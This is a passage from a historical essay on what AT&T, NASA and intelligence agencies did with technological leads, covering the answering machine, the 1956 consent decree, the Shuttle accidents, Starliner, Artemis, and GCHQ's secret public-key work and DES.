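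AT&T's managers decided not to develop the machine for sale. Company memoranda show that they expected that if calls might be recorded, businessmen would negotiate less freely by telephone and other people would stop using it to discuss illegal or immoral matters. Wiretapping was legal at the time, so callers already worried about privacy. An AT&T executive had written in 1930, well before Hickman's machine existed, that a reasonable chance of a recorder on the line "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone". A company that had failed to sell Poulsen's recorder claimed that AT&T stood to lose up to a third of its business, but that failure makes the company an unreliable source for the estimate.

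Saunders and Levine report two other motives for leaving the invention alone. AT&T wanted to control what customers attached to its lines, and it worried that moving into recording for radio and film would lead to antitrust action.

Secret recordings can do real harm, so the fear about privacy was reasonable, but it did not require keeping answering machines from the public. In 1947 the FCC allowed recorders on telephone lines as long as they gave a regular warning beep, and AT&T could have proposed something similar in 1934. Instead, from 1936, it offered a way to forward calls to a switchboard where live operators took messages, as Recording History describes. Magnetic answering machines reached American customers in the early 1950s, a little under twenty years after Hickman's.

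### Was the technology lost for sixty years?

The record contradicts Tim Wu's claims that AT&T ordered Bell Labs to stop all research into magnetic storage and concealed Hickman's work for more than sixty years. Hickman published an article called "Delayed Speech" in the company's magazine in June 1933, and his full paper appeared in the *Bell System Technical Journal* in 1937, with diagrams and measurements that any engineer could read. The main things that stayed out of public view until Clark's research were the answering machine and the memoranda about it.

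Bell Labs kept building recorders. In 1936 it made one that let people hear how they sounded on the telephone, and later showed it at the New York World's Fair. In 1940 Western Electric began making the Mirrophone, which recorded about a minute of speech. *Magnetic Recording Equipment* (Begun, 1949) lists its main uses as voice training and weather announcements within the telephone system, neither of which required customers to record one another.

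AT&T could not have held up all magnetic recording, because others were working on it too. German engineers showed the Magnetophon, which recorded on coated tape, in Berlin in August 1935, according to the Computer History Museum's *1935*. Its tape was much closer to that of later decades than Hickman's steel was. In the United States, small companies were selling a steel-tape recorder called the Soundmirror by 1939. But AT&T controlled the telephone line, and its ban on outside equipment stopped most customers from connecting another company's answering machine, however good it was.

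Mobile telephones are a weaker example of suppression, because the FCC deserves a good part of the blame for their delay. Tim Wu lists them among the technologies that AT&T suppressed or failed to market. Saunders and Levine argue that the company held back wireless telephony for over four decades by collecting patents and not using them, and they suspect that it wanted to protect its investment in wires. AT&T did buy up wireless telephony patents in the 1920s, but it opened a mobile telephone service in 1946, and its engineers worked out the basic idea of a cellular network the next year. The FCC then took decades to release enough radio frequencies.

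### Research with no early product

Bell Labs was mainly a development organisation. It had more than 14,000 employees in 1965, of whom about 6 per cent worked in its formal research department. Noll (2015), in *Memories*, estimates that research took about 12 per cent of the laboratory's budget, including research done in some of the development departments. That came to about 0.3 per cent of the Bell System's revenue.

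This small share supported work that no telephone company needed soon. In 1927 Clinton Davisson showed by experiment that electrons can behave as waves, which won him a Nobel Prize ten years later. In 1933, while looking for the source of static on transatlantic radiotelephone calls, Karl Jansky found radio waves coming from space. American Heritage's *Bell Labs Extraordinary Subsidiary* credits him with founding radio astronomy. In 1948 Claude Shannon published the first paper on information theory, the mathematics of how much information a message can carry.

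Noll, who worked at Bell Labs during the 1960s, believes that the monopoly gave its scientists the freedom to do long-term research. Tim Wu, though far more critical of AT&T, largely agrees and compares the higher telephone prices to a tax that paid for basic science. The money was steady because regulators let the company recover its costs and no rival could undercut it.

Researchers at Bell Labs had limited freedom. Davisson had to persuade his managers to let him study electron waves. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* describes the laboratory's early commitment to basic research as "hit-or-miss". Bell Labs did little to follow up Jansky's discovery, and an engineer named Grote Reber built the first dish-shaped radio telescope in his back garden in Illinois in 1937.

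None of this research threatened the telephone business, but Hickman's answering machine seemed to. This fits what economists call the replacement effect, in which a monopolist has less reason to introduce a product that would displace profits it already earns. The managers were probably wrong about the threat, though. The machine would have let the company charge for calls that otherwise went unanswered, and people kept using the telephone after recorders became common.

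### The transistor and the antitrust suit

John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first transistor at Bell Labs in December 1947. A transistor amplifies or switches an electric current, as a vacuum tube does, but it is smaller, uses less power and has no filament to burn out. The telephone network needed huge numbers of amplifiers and switches, so AT&T had a strong reason to develop the transistor.

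AT&T also shared the transistor with other companies. Bell Labs announced the invention in June 1948. In April 1952 it held a nine-day course for engineers from about forty companies, each of which had paid a $25,000 advance on royalties. The engineers learned how to make transistors and toured Western Electric's factory. Two years later, one of the companies, Texas Instruments, was supplying transistors for a pocket radio.

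An antitrust suit helps to explain this generosity. In January 1949 the Justice Department accused AT&T and Western Electric of monopolising telephone equipment and asked the court to separate them. The suit gave AT&T good reason not to start a second monopoly in electronics. The 1948 announcement came before the suit, so the suit cannot explain it, but AT&T had been worrying about antitrust law since at least 1913.

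AT&T had other reasons to share the transistor. The armed forces paid for some of the work and wanted many suppliers. AT&T expected to buy and use transistors for decades, so it would benefit if other companies made them better and cheaper, and its licences often gave it access to other companies' patents in return. It also lost little by helping makers of radios or hearing aids, because it sold neither. Nobody can say how much each reason mattered, but since they all favoured sharing, the transistor is a poor guide to what AT&T would have done if sharing had hurt its business.

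### The 1956 consent decree

AT&T and the government settled the suit in January 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. AT&T had to license all of its roughly 8,000 existing patents royalty-free and future patents at reasonable rates. It also had to stay out of most businesses other than regulated telephone service and government work. In return it kept Western Electric, which the government had wanted to split off.

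Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used the 1956 decree to test whether a dominant company's patents hold back other inventors. They counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, since inventors often cite the patents they build on. To estimate how many citations Bell's patents would have received without the decree, they used other companies' patents from the same year and field of technology that had been cited as often as Bell's before the suit began. The decree did not make these other patents any freer to use.

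Citations to Bell's patents rose by 17 per cent relative to the comparison group. Watzinger and colleagues found that young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. This suggests that the patents had been keeping such companies out, perhaps because a small firm had less to offer AT&T in exchange for a licence. Citations are an imperfect measure of use, because inventors can use an idea without citing it and cite patents they barely use.

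The increase appeared only outside telecommunications. A company could now use a Bell patent freely in a computer and sell the computer to anyone. But a company that used one in a telephone switch still had almost nobody to sell the switch to, because AT&T's operating companies bought theirs from Western Electric.

The decree also shaped what AT&T did with later inventions. Bell Labs programmers developed the Unix operating system starting in 1969. Because the decree kept AT&T out of the ordinary software business, the company licensed Unix to universities for very little money. Unix spread widely as a result, though AT&T had not set out to give it away.

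### What happened after the breakup of 1984

In the breakup, AT&T lost its local telephone companies, which were now free to buy equipment from anyone. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that American patenting in telecommunications then rose by 19 per cent. Companies with no connection to the Bell System drove the increase. The Bell System's successors patented less but produced no fewer top inventions.

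A few years after the breakup, the National Science Foundation asked Noll to study its effects. He concluded that funding and staffing for research and development had held up well, but he saw good reasons to worry about the future. The new companies had less freedom to pay for research that might take twenty years to become useful, and the owners of Bell Labs eventually split it up and sold parts of it.

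The two findings are about different things. Patent counts show that more companies were inventing more telephone technology, much of which they could hope to sell soon. The counts would barely reflect the loss of a researcher like Jansky, whose discovery did not lead to a product. Some of the gain in patents may also have come from computers and optical fibre, which were changing the industry in the same years. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) warns that there is little evidence on breakups in general and that they can be enormously costly.

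### Reliability as a form of safety work

A telephone network does most of its harm when it fails, for example when someone cannot call an ambulance. Reliability work was therefore the closest thing the Bell System had to safety work, and the company did a great deal of it while it had no competitor.

ETHW's *Bell Telephone Laboratories, Inc. List of Significant Innovations & Discoveries (1925-1983)* dates Walter Shewhart's theory of statistical quality control to 1925, Bell Labs' first year. His main tool was the control chart, on which an inspector plots the average measurement of a few items from each batch. When only chance is at work, nearly all the averages fall within three standard deviations of the usual value, so a point outside those limits suggests a real fault, such as a worn tool. Managers can also use the chart to decide when to leave a machine alone, because adjusting it after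 every small variation makes the product less consistent.

Forty years later Bell Labs set a target for its first large electronic switching system, which entered service in New Jersey in 1965. Each switch was to be out of action for no more than two hours in forty years, an average of three minutes a year, or 99.9994 per cent availability. To approach this target, the designers gave each switch two central processors that did the same work and compared results. If the results differed, the system ran tests to find the faulty processor and carried on with the other. Early switches did not always meet the target.

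AT&T had a practical reason to make its equipment durable. It owned the telephones in people's homes as well as the switches, so it paid for every repair. A manufacturer that sells telephones and doesn't have to repair them saves money by making them flimsy, but AT&T would have had to send someone to fix them.

AT&T dismissed at least one good idea about reliability. In the 1960s the engineer Paul Baran tried to interest the company in packet switching, which breaks messages into small pieces that can take different routes. He wanted a network that could survive a nuclear attack. AT&T thought the idea preposterous, according to Communications of the ACM, and Baran later complained that its staff believed nobody outside the Bell System knew anything.

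### How the profit rule paid for reliability

Regulators let AT&T charge enough to cover its running costs and earn a set percentage on the money it had invested in equipment. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that such a rule can encourage a company to invest too much, which is called the Averch-Johnson effect. It arises when the permitted return is higher than what the company pays to raise money.

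Suppose investors want a return of 6 per cent a year and the regulator allows 8 per cent. Automatic backup equipment costing 100 million dollars would save the company 5 million a year in wages. Leaving aside taxes and wear, the equipment costs 6 million a year to finance, so an unregulated company would lose a million a year by buying it. The regulated company may add 8 million a year to its charges for the equipment but must subtract the 5 million it saves in wages, so its customers pay 3 million more. Of that 3 million, the company keeps 2 million after paying its investors, and the other million is waste.

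Under these conditions, duplicate processors and sturdy telephones could raise AT&T's profits even where they cost more than they were worth. The engineers may have cared about good service, but the rule also made it easy for their managers to approve the spending. It did not encourage cheap improvements in the same way. A better maintenance routine that needed no new equipment would have added nothing to the investment on which AT&T earned its return.

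Economists disagree about how strong the effect was. Regulators could refuse to count wasteful equipment as investment, and the incentive reverses if the permitted return falls below the cost of raising money. The rule also explains spending on development better than spending on research. Western Electric paid for most of the development at Bell Labs and could recover the cost in the price of its equipment, which then counted as investment by the telephone companies. It is less clear how research such as Davisson's work on electrons would have increased that investment.

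### The network failure of January 1990

On 15 January 1990, six years after the breakup, AT&T's long-distance network failed across the country for about nine hours, and roughly half the calls attempted on it did not connect. The failure began when a switch in New York detected a minor fault and went out of service for a few seconds to reset. When it came back, its messages to other switches triggered an error in software that AT&T had installed the month before. Those switches reset too, and each could then disrupt its neighbours in the same way. Duplicate processors did not prevent the failure because both copies ran the same faulty program.

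One failure cannot show that long-distance competition had made AT&T careless. If such a failure happened on average once in twenty years, with or without competition, there would still be about a one in four chance of at least one in the six years after the breakup.

The technology had also changed. By 1990 the switches depended far more on shared software than they had for most of the monopoly, so one error could spread across the country in minutes. The old network had suffered serious but more local failures, such as a fire in a New York telephone exchange in February 1975 that cut off more than 170,000 telephones, some for about three weeks. Competition even limited the damage in 1990, because customers who knew the right access code could place calls through MCI or Sprint.

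A fair test would compare how often calls failed before and after 1984, allowing for the change in equipment. The records needed are poor, because the FCC didn't require reports of large outages until 1992.

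## What happened to safety at NASA after the race to the Moon?

NASA let its safety organisation weaken after the Moon landings, and it lost two Space Shuttle crews, in 1986 and 2003, to faults that its engineers already knew about. This counts against the idea that a leader without a close rival will take more care. But NASA also had much less money than during the race, and some of the habits behind the accidents began before it won.

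### The fire of 1967

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in an Apollo capsule on the launch pad when a fire broke out, probably because of an electrical fault. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, which made even nylon burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut, and the crew died before anyone could reach them.

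NASA had not classified the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel. American astronauts had also flown sixteen missions in pure oxygen without a fire, which made the practice look safer than it was.

NASA then waited 21 months before flying another crew, although President Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline was approaching. Engineers replaced materials that burned easily, designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an expert group that still reviews NASA's work. All these reforms came while the United States was racing the Soviet Union.

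The race also led NASA to take risks. In August 1968 its managers began planning to send Apollo 8 around the Moon that December, on a type of rocket that had never carried people and had lost two engines on its previous flight. The lunar lander was behind schedule, and the CIA had warned that a Soviet crew might fly around the Moon first.

All eleven Apollo crews that flew came home, though an exploding oxygen tank nearly killed the crew of Apollo 13. Eleven flights are too few to show that Apollo was safer than what followed. The absence of deaths rules out only a fatal accident risk above about 24 per cent per flight, with 95 per cent confidence.

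### Less money and fewer safety staff

NASA received about 4.4 per cent of federal spending in 1966, 2.3 per cent in 1969 and just under 1 per cent in 1975. More than half of the fall came by 1969, the year of the first Moon landing. By then NASA had finished its most expensive construction, and the Vietnam War was competing for money. Winning the race then removed the best argument against further cuts.

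NASA cut its safety staff faster than the rest of its workforce. Figures released by Senator Albert Gore in 1986 showed that the agency had lost about 70 per cent of its safety and quality staff since 1970, while its total workforce had fallen by about 30 per cent. Some reduction made sense after NASA stopped building several new spacecraft at the same time, but the Shuttle was also new and was more complicated than its predecessors.

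The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, described what remained of NASA's safety work by 1986. The Chief Engineer, who was responsible for safety across NASA, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the Shuttle's rockets, the head of quality reported to the director who oversaw the rockets' development. A crew safety panel met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, but NASA had let it lapse by 1981. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring Marshall to report most safety problems and trends to the managers of the whole Shuttle programme.

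Managers declared the Shuttle "operational" in 1982, after four test flights, and apparently thought it therefore needed less checking. The Rogers Commission thought it needed more, because more flights produced more faults to track.

### Pressure without a superpower rival

NASA persuaded President Nixon to approve the Shuttle in January 1972 partly by promising a cheap way to reach orbit. The Shuttle could be cheap only if it flew often, because the workforce and launch sites cost about the same no matter how many flights there were. Early plans assumed around 50 flights a year. In the mid-1980s NASA was aiming for 24 a year by 1990, but it managed only nine in 1985.

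The government moved most of its satellites, civil and military, onto the Shuttle to fill these flights, and began to retire its other large rockets. NASA now had a near-monopoly on American launches, so if the Shuttle stopped flying, spy satellites, planetary probes and paying customers would all have to wait.

NASA did face some competition. Europe's Ariane rocket was attracting commercial satellites, and the Air Force, doubting the Shuttle would always be available, had won permission to buy a few large rockets of its own. Neither threatened American leadership as the Soviet Moon programme once had, but both weakened the case NASA had made for its budget, and the agency had to keep flying more often to show that the case was sound.

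### Challenger

The Shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. When a booster ignited, the pressure bent its walls and opened a small gap at the joint. Hot gas could escape unless the O-rings sprang back and filled the gap within a fraction of a second, and cold rubber springs back slowly.

On the first nine flights, engineers found only one case of damage to the O-rings in these joints. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, more than half the missions had O-ring damage, according to the Rogers Commission. A safety check probably contributed to the damage. Technicians tested the seals by pumping gas between the O-rings, and after NASA doubled the test pressure, the gas sometimes blew holes through the putty that protected the rings from the rocket's heat.

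The damage also exceeded predictions. Engineers had expected hot gas to erode no more than 0.070 inches of the main O-ring in the joint at a booster's nozzle, but on a flight in April 1985 it eroded 0.171 inches. Marshall placed a formal constraint on the next six launches, but its managers waived it each time without telling their superiors. Nobody analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of quality, later admitted that the data "just jumps off the page" when assembled properly.

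On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch with joints colder than 53°F (12°C). The coldest earlier flight had launched with joints at that temperature and had some of the worst joint damage. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected that a warm flight had been damaged too. The engineers had not plotted all the flights on one chart, which would have shown damage on every flight with joints below 65°F and none on most of the warmer ones.

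Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the call, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people aboard died. The Rogers Commission titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program" because its witnesses had talked for hours about the decision without mentioning NASA's safety staff.

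### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the Shuttle. Working engineers put the risk at about one in 100, and managers put it at one in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. If the engineers were right, it had a 22 per cent chance of losing at least one in its first 25 flights.

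NASA's distrust of statistical risk estimates dated from the race to the Moon. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, who ran reliability and safety during Apollo, as believing that statistics "have no place in engineering anywhere". He thought that careful design reduced risk, and his view prevailed at NASA in the 1970s. This approach may have served Apollo well, because Apollo had the money for careful design and many inspectors. In the Shuttle program, it allowed managers to believe a risk estimate that nobody had derived from the Shuttle's record.

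Feynman also attacked managers' reasoning about the O-rings. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through, and managers called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. A bridge has no safety factor if an ordinary load cracks one of its beams a third of the way through, because the crack means something is wrong with the design.

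### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules and had still gradually come to accept a dangerous fault, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the common account that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

Engineers first see a part behave in a way its design does not allow for. They study the problem, find a reason to think the damage will stay within limits, and record it as an acceptable risk. The next flight succeeds, which seems to confirm their judgement, so they come to expect the damage. When a worse case appears, they compare it with the last one they accepted rather than with the original design, so it looks like a small change.

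One objection to Vaughan's account is that some engineers had not accepted the fault. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his managers in July 1985 that a failed seal could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order", and he argued against the launch the night before it. Vaughan could reply that Thiokol's engineers had gone along with many earlier flights. But by that night the disagreement was open, and the managers used their rank to overrule the engineers. The sociologist Charles Perrow therefore thought Vaughan had put too much weight on shared culture and too little on power.

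The idea is also easier to apply in hindsight. Every complicated machine surprises its designers, and engineers must decide which surprises are acceptable. The label explains nothing if people apply it only after an accident. It is more useful with a test that engineers can apply beforehand, such as whether they understand the cause of the damage and can predict how bad it will be. The O-ring damage failed that test in April 1985.

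*The Challenger Launch Decision* was unusual in going back to the original documents. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says most journalists and academics relied on the Rogers Commission's evidence and merely added support for its view that bad communication was to blame.

### Columbia

NASA took 32 months to redesign the joint and fly again. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam about the size of a briefcase broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered the hole as Columbia returned on 1 February, and the Shuttle broke up over Texas, killing its crew of seven.

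The design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam, but it had done so on more than 80 per cent of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. The foam had usually damaged only the heat-resistant tiles, so managers came to see the damage as a repair job between flights. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers asked for a study and let the Shuttle keep flying.

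NASA's managers also had a deadline to launch Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004. The station was billions of dollars over budget, and meeting the date would show the White House and Congress that NASA could manage the project. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) calls the deadline artificial and blames it for intense schedule pressure. Managers even had a screensaver that counted down to the date. If they had classed October's foam loss as a serious anomaly, they would have had to deal with it before the next launch.

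While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get military images of the wing. Managers turned the requests down or let them lapse because nobody could show a formal requirement for the pictures. The head of the mission management team also thought little could be done if the damage was serious. The accident investigation board disagreed, judging that if NASA had understood the damage within the first week, it might have sent the Shuttle Atlantis to rescue the crew, though with great difficulty and some risk.

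Before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, managers expected engineers to prove that there was danger. In 2003, Columbia's engineers needed pictures to prove it, but their managers would not request any without proof first.

Some of the reforms after Challenger were incomplete, and others wore away. NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters but did not give it the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended, so safety staff at each centre still answered to that centre's director. During the 1990s the Shuttle programme lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power, and NASA handed some of its safety oversight to contractors. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, says the workforce was also cut by 40 per cent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, even when they had the tools to do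 better.

### How dangerous the Shuttle had been

In September 2001, a senior NASA official told Congress that the agency had cut the Shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. He was probably right that the risk had fallen. Around 2010, NASA analysts led by Teri Hamlin used what engineers had learned since 1981 to estimate the risk on earlier flights. They put the chance of losing the crew at about one in ten on the early flights and about one in 90 on the last ones.

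Even the engineers who spoke to Feynman had therefore been far too optimistic. If each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, NASA had only about an 8 per cent chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without one. The calculated risk barely changed during those flights and fell sharply after NASA rebuilt the boosters. Repeated flights did little to make the Shuttle safer until an accident forced changes.

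The estimates depend on a model, but they suggest most of the danger was in the design from the start. The crew had no way to escape during most of the climb, and nobody could shut down the boosters once they were burning. NASA chose this design after the White House limited development funding to about half the cost of the version the agency preferred. Later cuts in safety staff could not have created those weaknesses, though more inspectors might have noticed them earlier.

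### Did the lost rival cause the decline?

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board treats the loss of a rival as an important factor in NASA's safety problems in the 1990s. When the Cold War ended, NASA lost its main political argument for human spaceflight and could not win budget increases, yet it kept its large ambitions. On this account, competition with the Soviet Union had indirectly protected astronauts by making Congress willing to fund human spaceflight. This explanation fits Columbia better than Challenger, which was lost during the Cold War.

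A shortage of money explains the Shuttle's design and the small safety staff, but not all the decisions. Marshall already had the O-ring data, and charting it for every flight would have taken a few hours. Pictures of Columbia's wing would have cost very little compared with the mission.

NASA was short of money, so it made promises, first to get the Shuttle approved and later to keep the station program going. Those promises explain why its managers did not want to hear bad news. The deadline for Node 2 can explain why they kept flying after October 2002, but they had tolerated foam loss from the tank since the first flight in 1981, long before anyone set that deadline.

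Before all three fatal accidents, NASA treated past success as proof of safety. It reasoned this way about pure oxygen in 1967, when it still had a rival and plenty of money. This habit probably led managers to overlook each fault, and NASA's budget and its promises left it little opportunity to stop and re-examine them. Losing its rival mattered mostly because it left NASA with less money.

This makes NASA a poor test of what a leader does with slack, because its lead gave it very little. A company with a monopoly can often raise its prices, but NASA depended on Congress, which saw less reason to fund it once the race was over.

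### Starliner

A more recent failure, involving Boeing's Starliner capsule, had little to do with a foreign rival. After the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the space station, so that it would still have one spacecraft if the other failed. Starliner had thruster failures on both of its flights without a crew, ten in 2019 and three in 2022 (*Boeing insists NASA criticism will reinforce efforts on Starliner*, 2026).

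In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner was carrying two astronauts when five thrusters cut out near the space station, and the crew temporarily lost full control. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters and the capsule docked. NASA later brought it back empty. The astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule after 286 days in orbit, according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026).

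When NASA released its Starliner investigation in February 2026, it admitted that wanting two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions. The investigators also blamed a hands-off contract that left NASA knowing too little about the spacecraft, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026). More than 30 launch attempts had worn people down. One employee told the investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." Wattles (2026) reports in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’* that NASA had at first let the programme that oversaw Starliner investigate itself.

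Much of this resembles the Shuttle accidents, but NASA's managers eventually decided not to risk bringing the crew home on Starliner. They had that choice because SpaceX had a working capsule, whereas the Shuttle's managers had no other American spacecraft. Having a second supplier made caution easier, although the wish to keep two suppliers had helped put the astronauts on Starliner. Associated Press' *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) says that no astronauts will fly on Starliner again until 2028.

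### The new race to the Moon

NASA again has a declared rival, China. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, wants Americans back on the Moon before China lands there and before President Trump leaves office in January 2029, according to Smith's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). But NASA's funding has not returned to 1960s levels. It receives less than 0.5 per cent of federal spending, and its safety panel has warned that the agency's staff is the smallest since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*.

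The first crewed flight of Artemis, the new Moon programme, raised safety concerns again. The Orion capsule's heat shield had come back from an uncrewed flight in 2022 with unexpected damage. In April 2026, NASA flew four astronauts around the Moon with a nearly identical shield, but changed the re-entry path. *Artemis II’s return to Earth will test Orion’s biggest flaw* (Wattles, 2026) quotes Charlie Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield expert, who called the plan "crazy". Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, who had served on the independent review, called the shield "deviant" but thought NASA understood the problem.

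NASA (2026) has since reported that the shield performed as expected. One safe return is weak evidence that the decision was right, since the Shuttle also returned safely from many flights with damaged O-rings. NASA's response to the problem is better evidence. It spent about two years looking for the cause and changed the flight because of what it found, while Marshall had done much less about the O-rings.

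NASA also changed its landing plan after a safety warning. In February 2026, its safety panel called Artemis III, then the first planned landing, a high risk. *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* reports the panel's concern about a "stacking of firsts", including a new lander, new spacesuits and refuelling in orbit. Two days after the panel's report, NASA announced that Artemis III would instead practise docking with the landers in Earth orbit. *Artemis Rewritten* (Chandra, 2026) gives 2028 as the new target for the first landing, on Artemis IV. The panel had raised many of the same concerns in earlier years, so it is hard to say how much its latest report influenced the decision, but NASA did add a test flight despite the new Moon race.

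NASA has kept its deadline, though, and in October 2026 the panel said it would ask the agency to re-examine Artemis IV. NASA's inspector general had already found gaps in the planned tests of the landers and noted that NASA could not rescue a crew stranded on the Moon, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026). Before astronauts use a lander, NASA requires it to land once without a crew and restart its engine, but does not require it to take off and return to orbit. Apollo's landers had not made that take-off before astronauts depended on it either, but their engines used propellants that ignite on contact. The new landers will use very cold liquid propellants, which nobody has used on the Moon.

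## What did intelligence agencies do with secret leads in cryptography?

Intelligence agencies mostly used their secret leads in cryptography to read other people's messages, or left them unused. The public gained some protection, most clearly from the American encryption standard of the 1970s, but the agencies withheld the knowledge behind it. They also could not reliably tell when a lead had ended.

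### Reading messages or protecting them

A signals intelligence agency usually both reads foreign messages and protects those of its own government. If its mathematicians find a new way to break ciphers, the agency can use it on foreign traffic for as long as foreigners keep using weak ciphers. It can also strengthen its own government's ciphers with little risk of revealing the method, since outsiders rarely see how those ciphers work.

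Protecting banks and ordinary citizens is harder because companies sell their ciphers openly. A foreign expert who studies an odd feature of a design may work out the reason for it, and that expert's government can then fix its own ciphers. The United States had less of this problem with the atomic bomb, since it could make a bomb safer in a fire without helping the Soviet Union build one.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

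Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key beforehand. This was expensive for armed forces with thousands of radios, and in 1969 James Ellis, an engineer at Britain's GCHQ, began to look for a way around it. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces his inspiration to an unknown wartime researcher at Bell Labs, who had suggested that the person receiving a telephone call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise. The receiver knew what the noise was and could subtract it, so the sender needed no secret.

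In January 1970 Ellis showed that a digital version was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician new to the agency, found a practical method in November 1973. It took him about half an hour, according to *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999).

Cocks used the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. Suppose the receiver chooses 3 and 11 and publishes only their product, 33. To send the message 2, the sender raises 2 to the 33rd power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 8. The receiver raises 8 to the 7th power, which gives 2,097,152, and divides by 33. The remainder is 2, the original message. In symbols, with *m* for the message, *c* for the encrypted version and *n* for the published number:

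c = mⁿ mod n, and m = cᵈ mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by *n*, and *d* is the receiver's secret, 7. To find *d*, the receiver subtracts one from each prime, which gives 2 and 10, and takes the smallest number divisible by both, which is 10. The secret is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 33 and then divided by 10. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11, but nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to split a product of two well-chosen primes hundreds of digits long in a reasonable time.

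A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, looked for a flaw in Cocks's method and found none. By January 1974 he had instead discovered another technique, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap.

GCHQ then did very little with these discoveries. Computers of the time were slow at arithmetic with the large numbers involved. The agency also doubted that the methods were secure, which Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* gives as the reported reason for its hesitation. Williamson himself wrote in 1976 that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he had no proof that it was secure. Secrecy made this doubt hard to settle, because people come to trust a cipher after many experts have tried and failed to break it, and GCHQ could show the idea only to a few colleagues with clearance.

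Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the idea in 1976, along with a method like Williamson's. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in 1977 with RSA. An O'Reilly textbook describes Cocks's system as a variant of RSA. These public versions later made it possible to send credit card numbers safely over the internet.

GCHQ still said nothing until December 1997, when it published the first of six internal papers written between 1970 and 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Ellis had died a few weeks earlier. GCHQ kept its work secret for 21 years after the idea became public, and for most of that time it was protecting little more than the fact that it had the idea first. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982, Ellis would say only that the academics had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had.

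### The Data Encryption Standard

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, around 1974, after a bank asked it to protect the messages sent by cash machines. The National Security Agency (NSA) gave technical advice, and the government adopted the cipher as a national standard in 1977. The government published the whole method but not the reasons for the design, so many people suspected a hidden weakness.

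Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had built DES to resist it.

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes part of the key into half of the message and passes the result through eight tables, called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. An attacker using differential cryptanalysis gets the target to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way, then compares the results. The cipher mixes in the key with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Both messages meet the same key, so it cancels out:

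(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker therefore knows how the inputs to a table differ without knowing the key. How the outputs differ is less predictable, but some differences are more common than others. In Coppersmith's example, 8 of the 32 possible input pairs produce the same output difference, whereas an even spread over the 16 possible differences would give 2 pairs each. The attacker can link likely differences from round to round to predict how some pairs of encrypted messages will differ. A pair that matches the prediction gives clues about the key.

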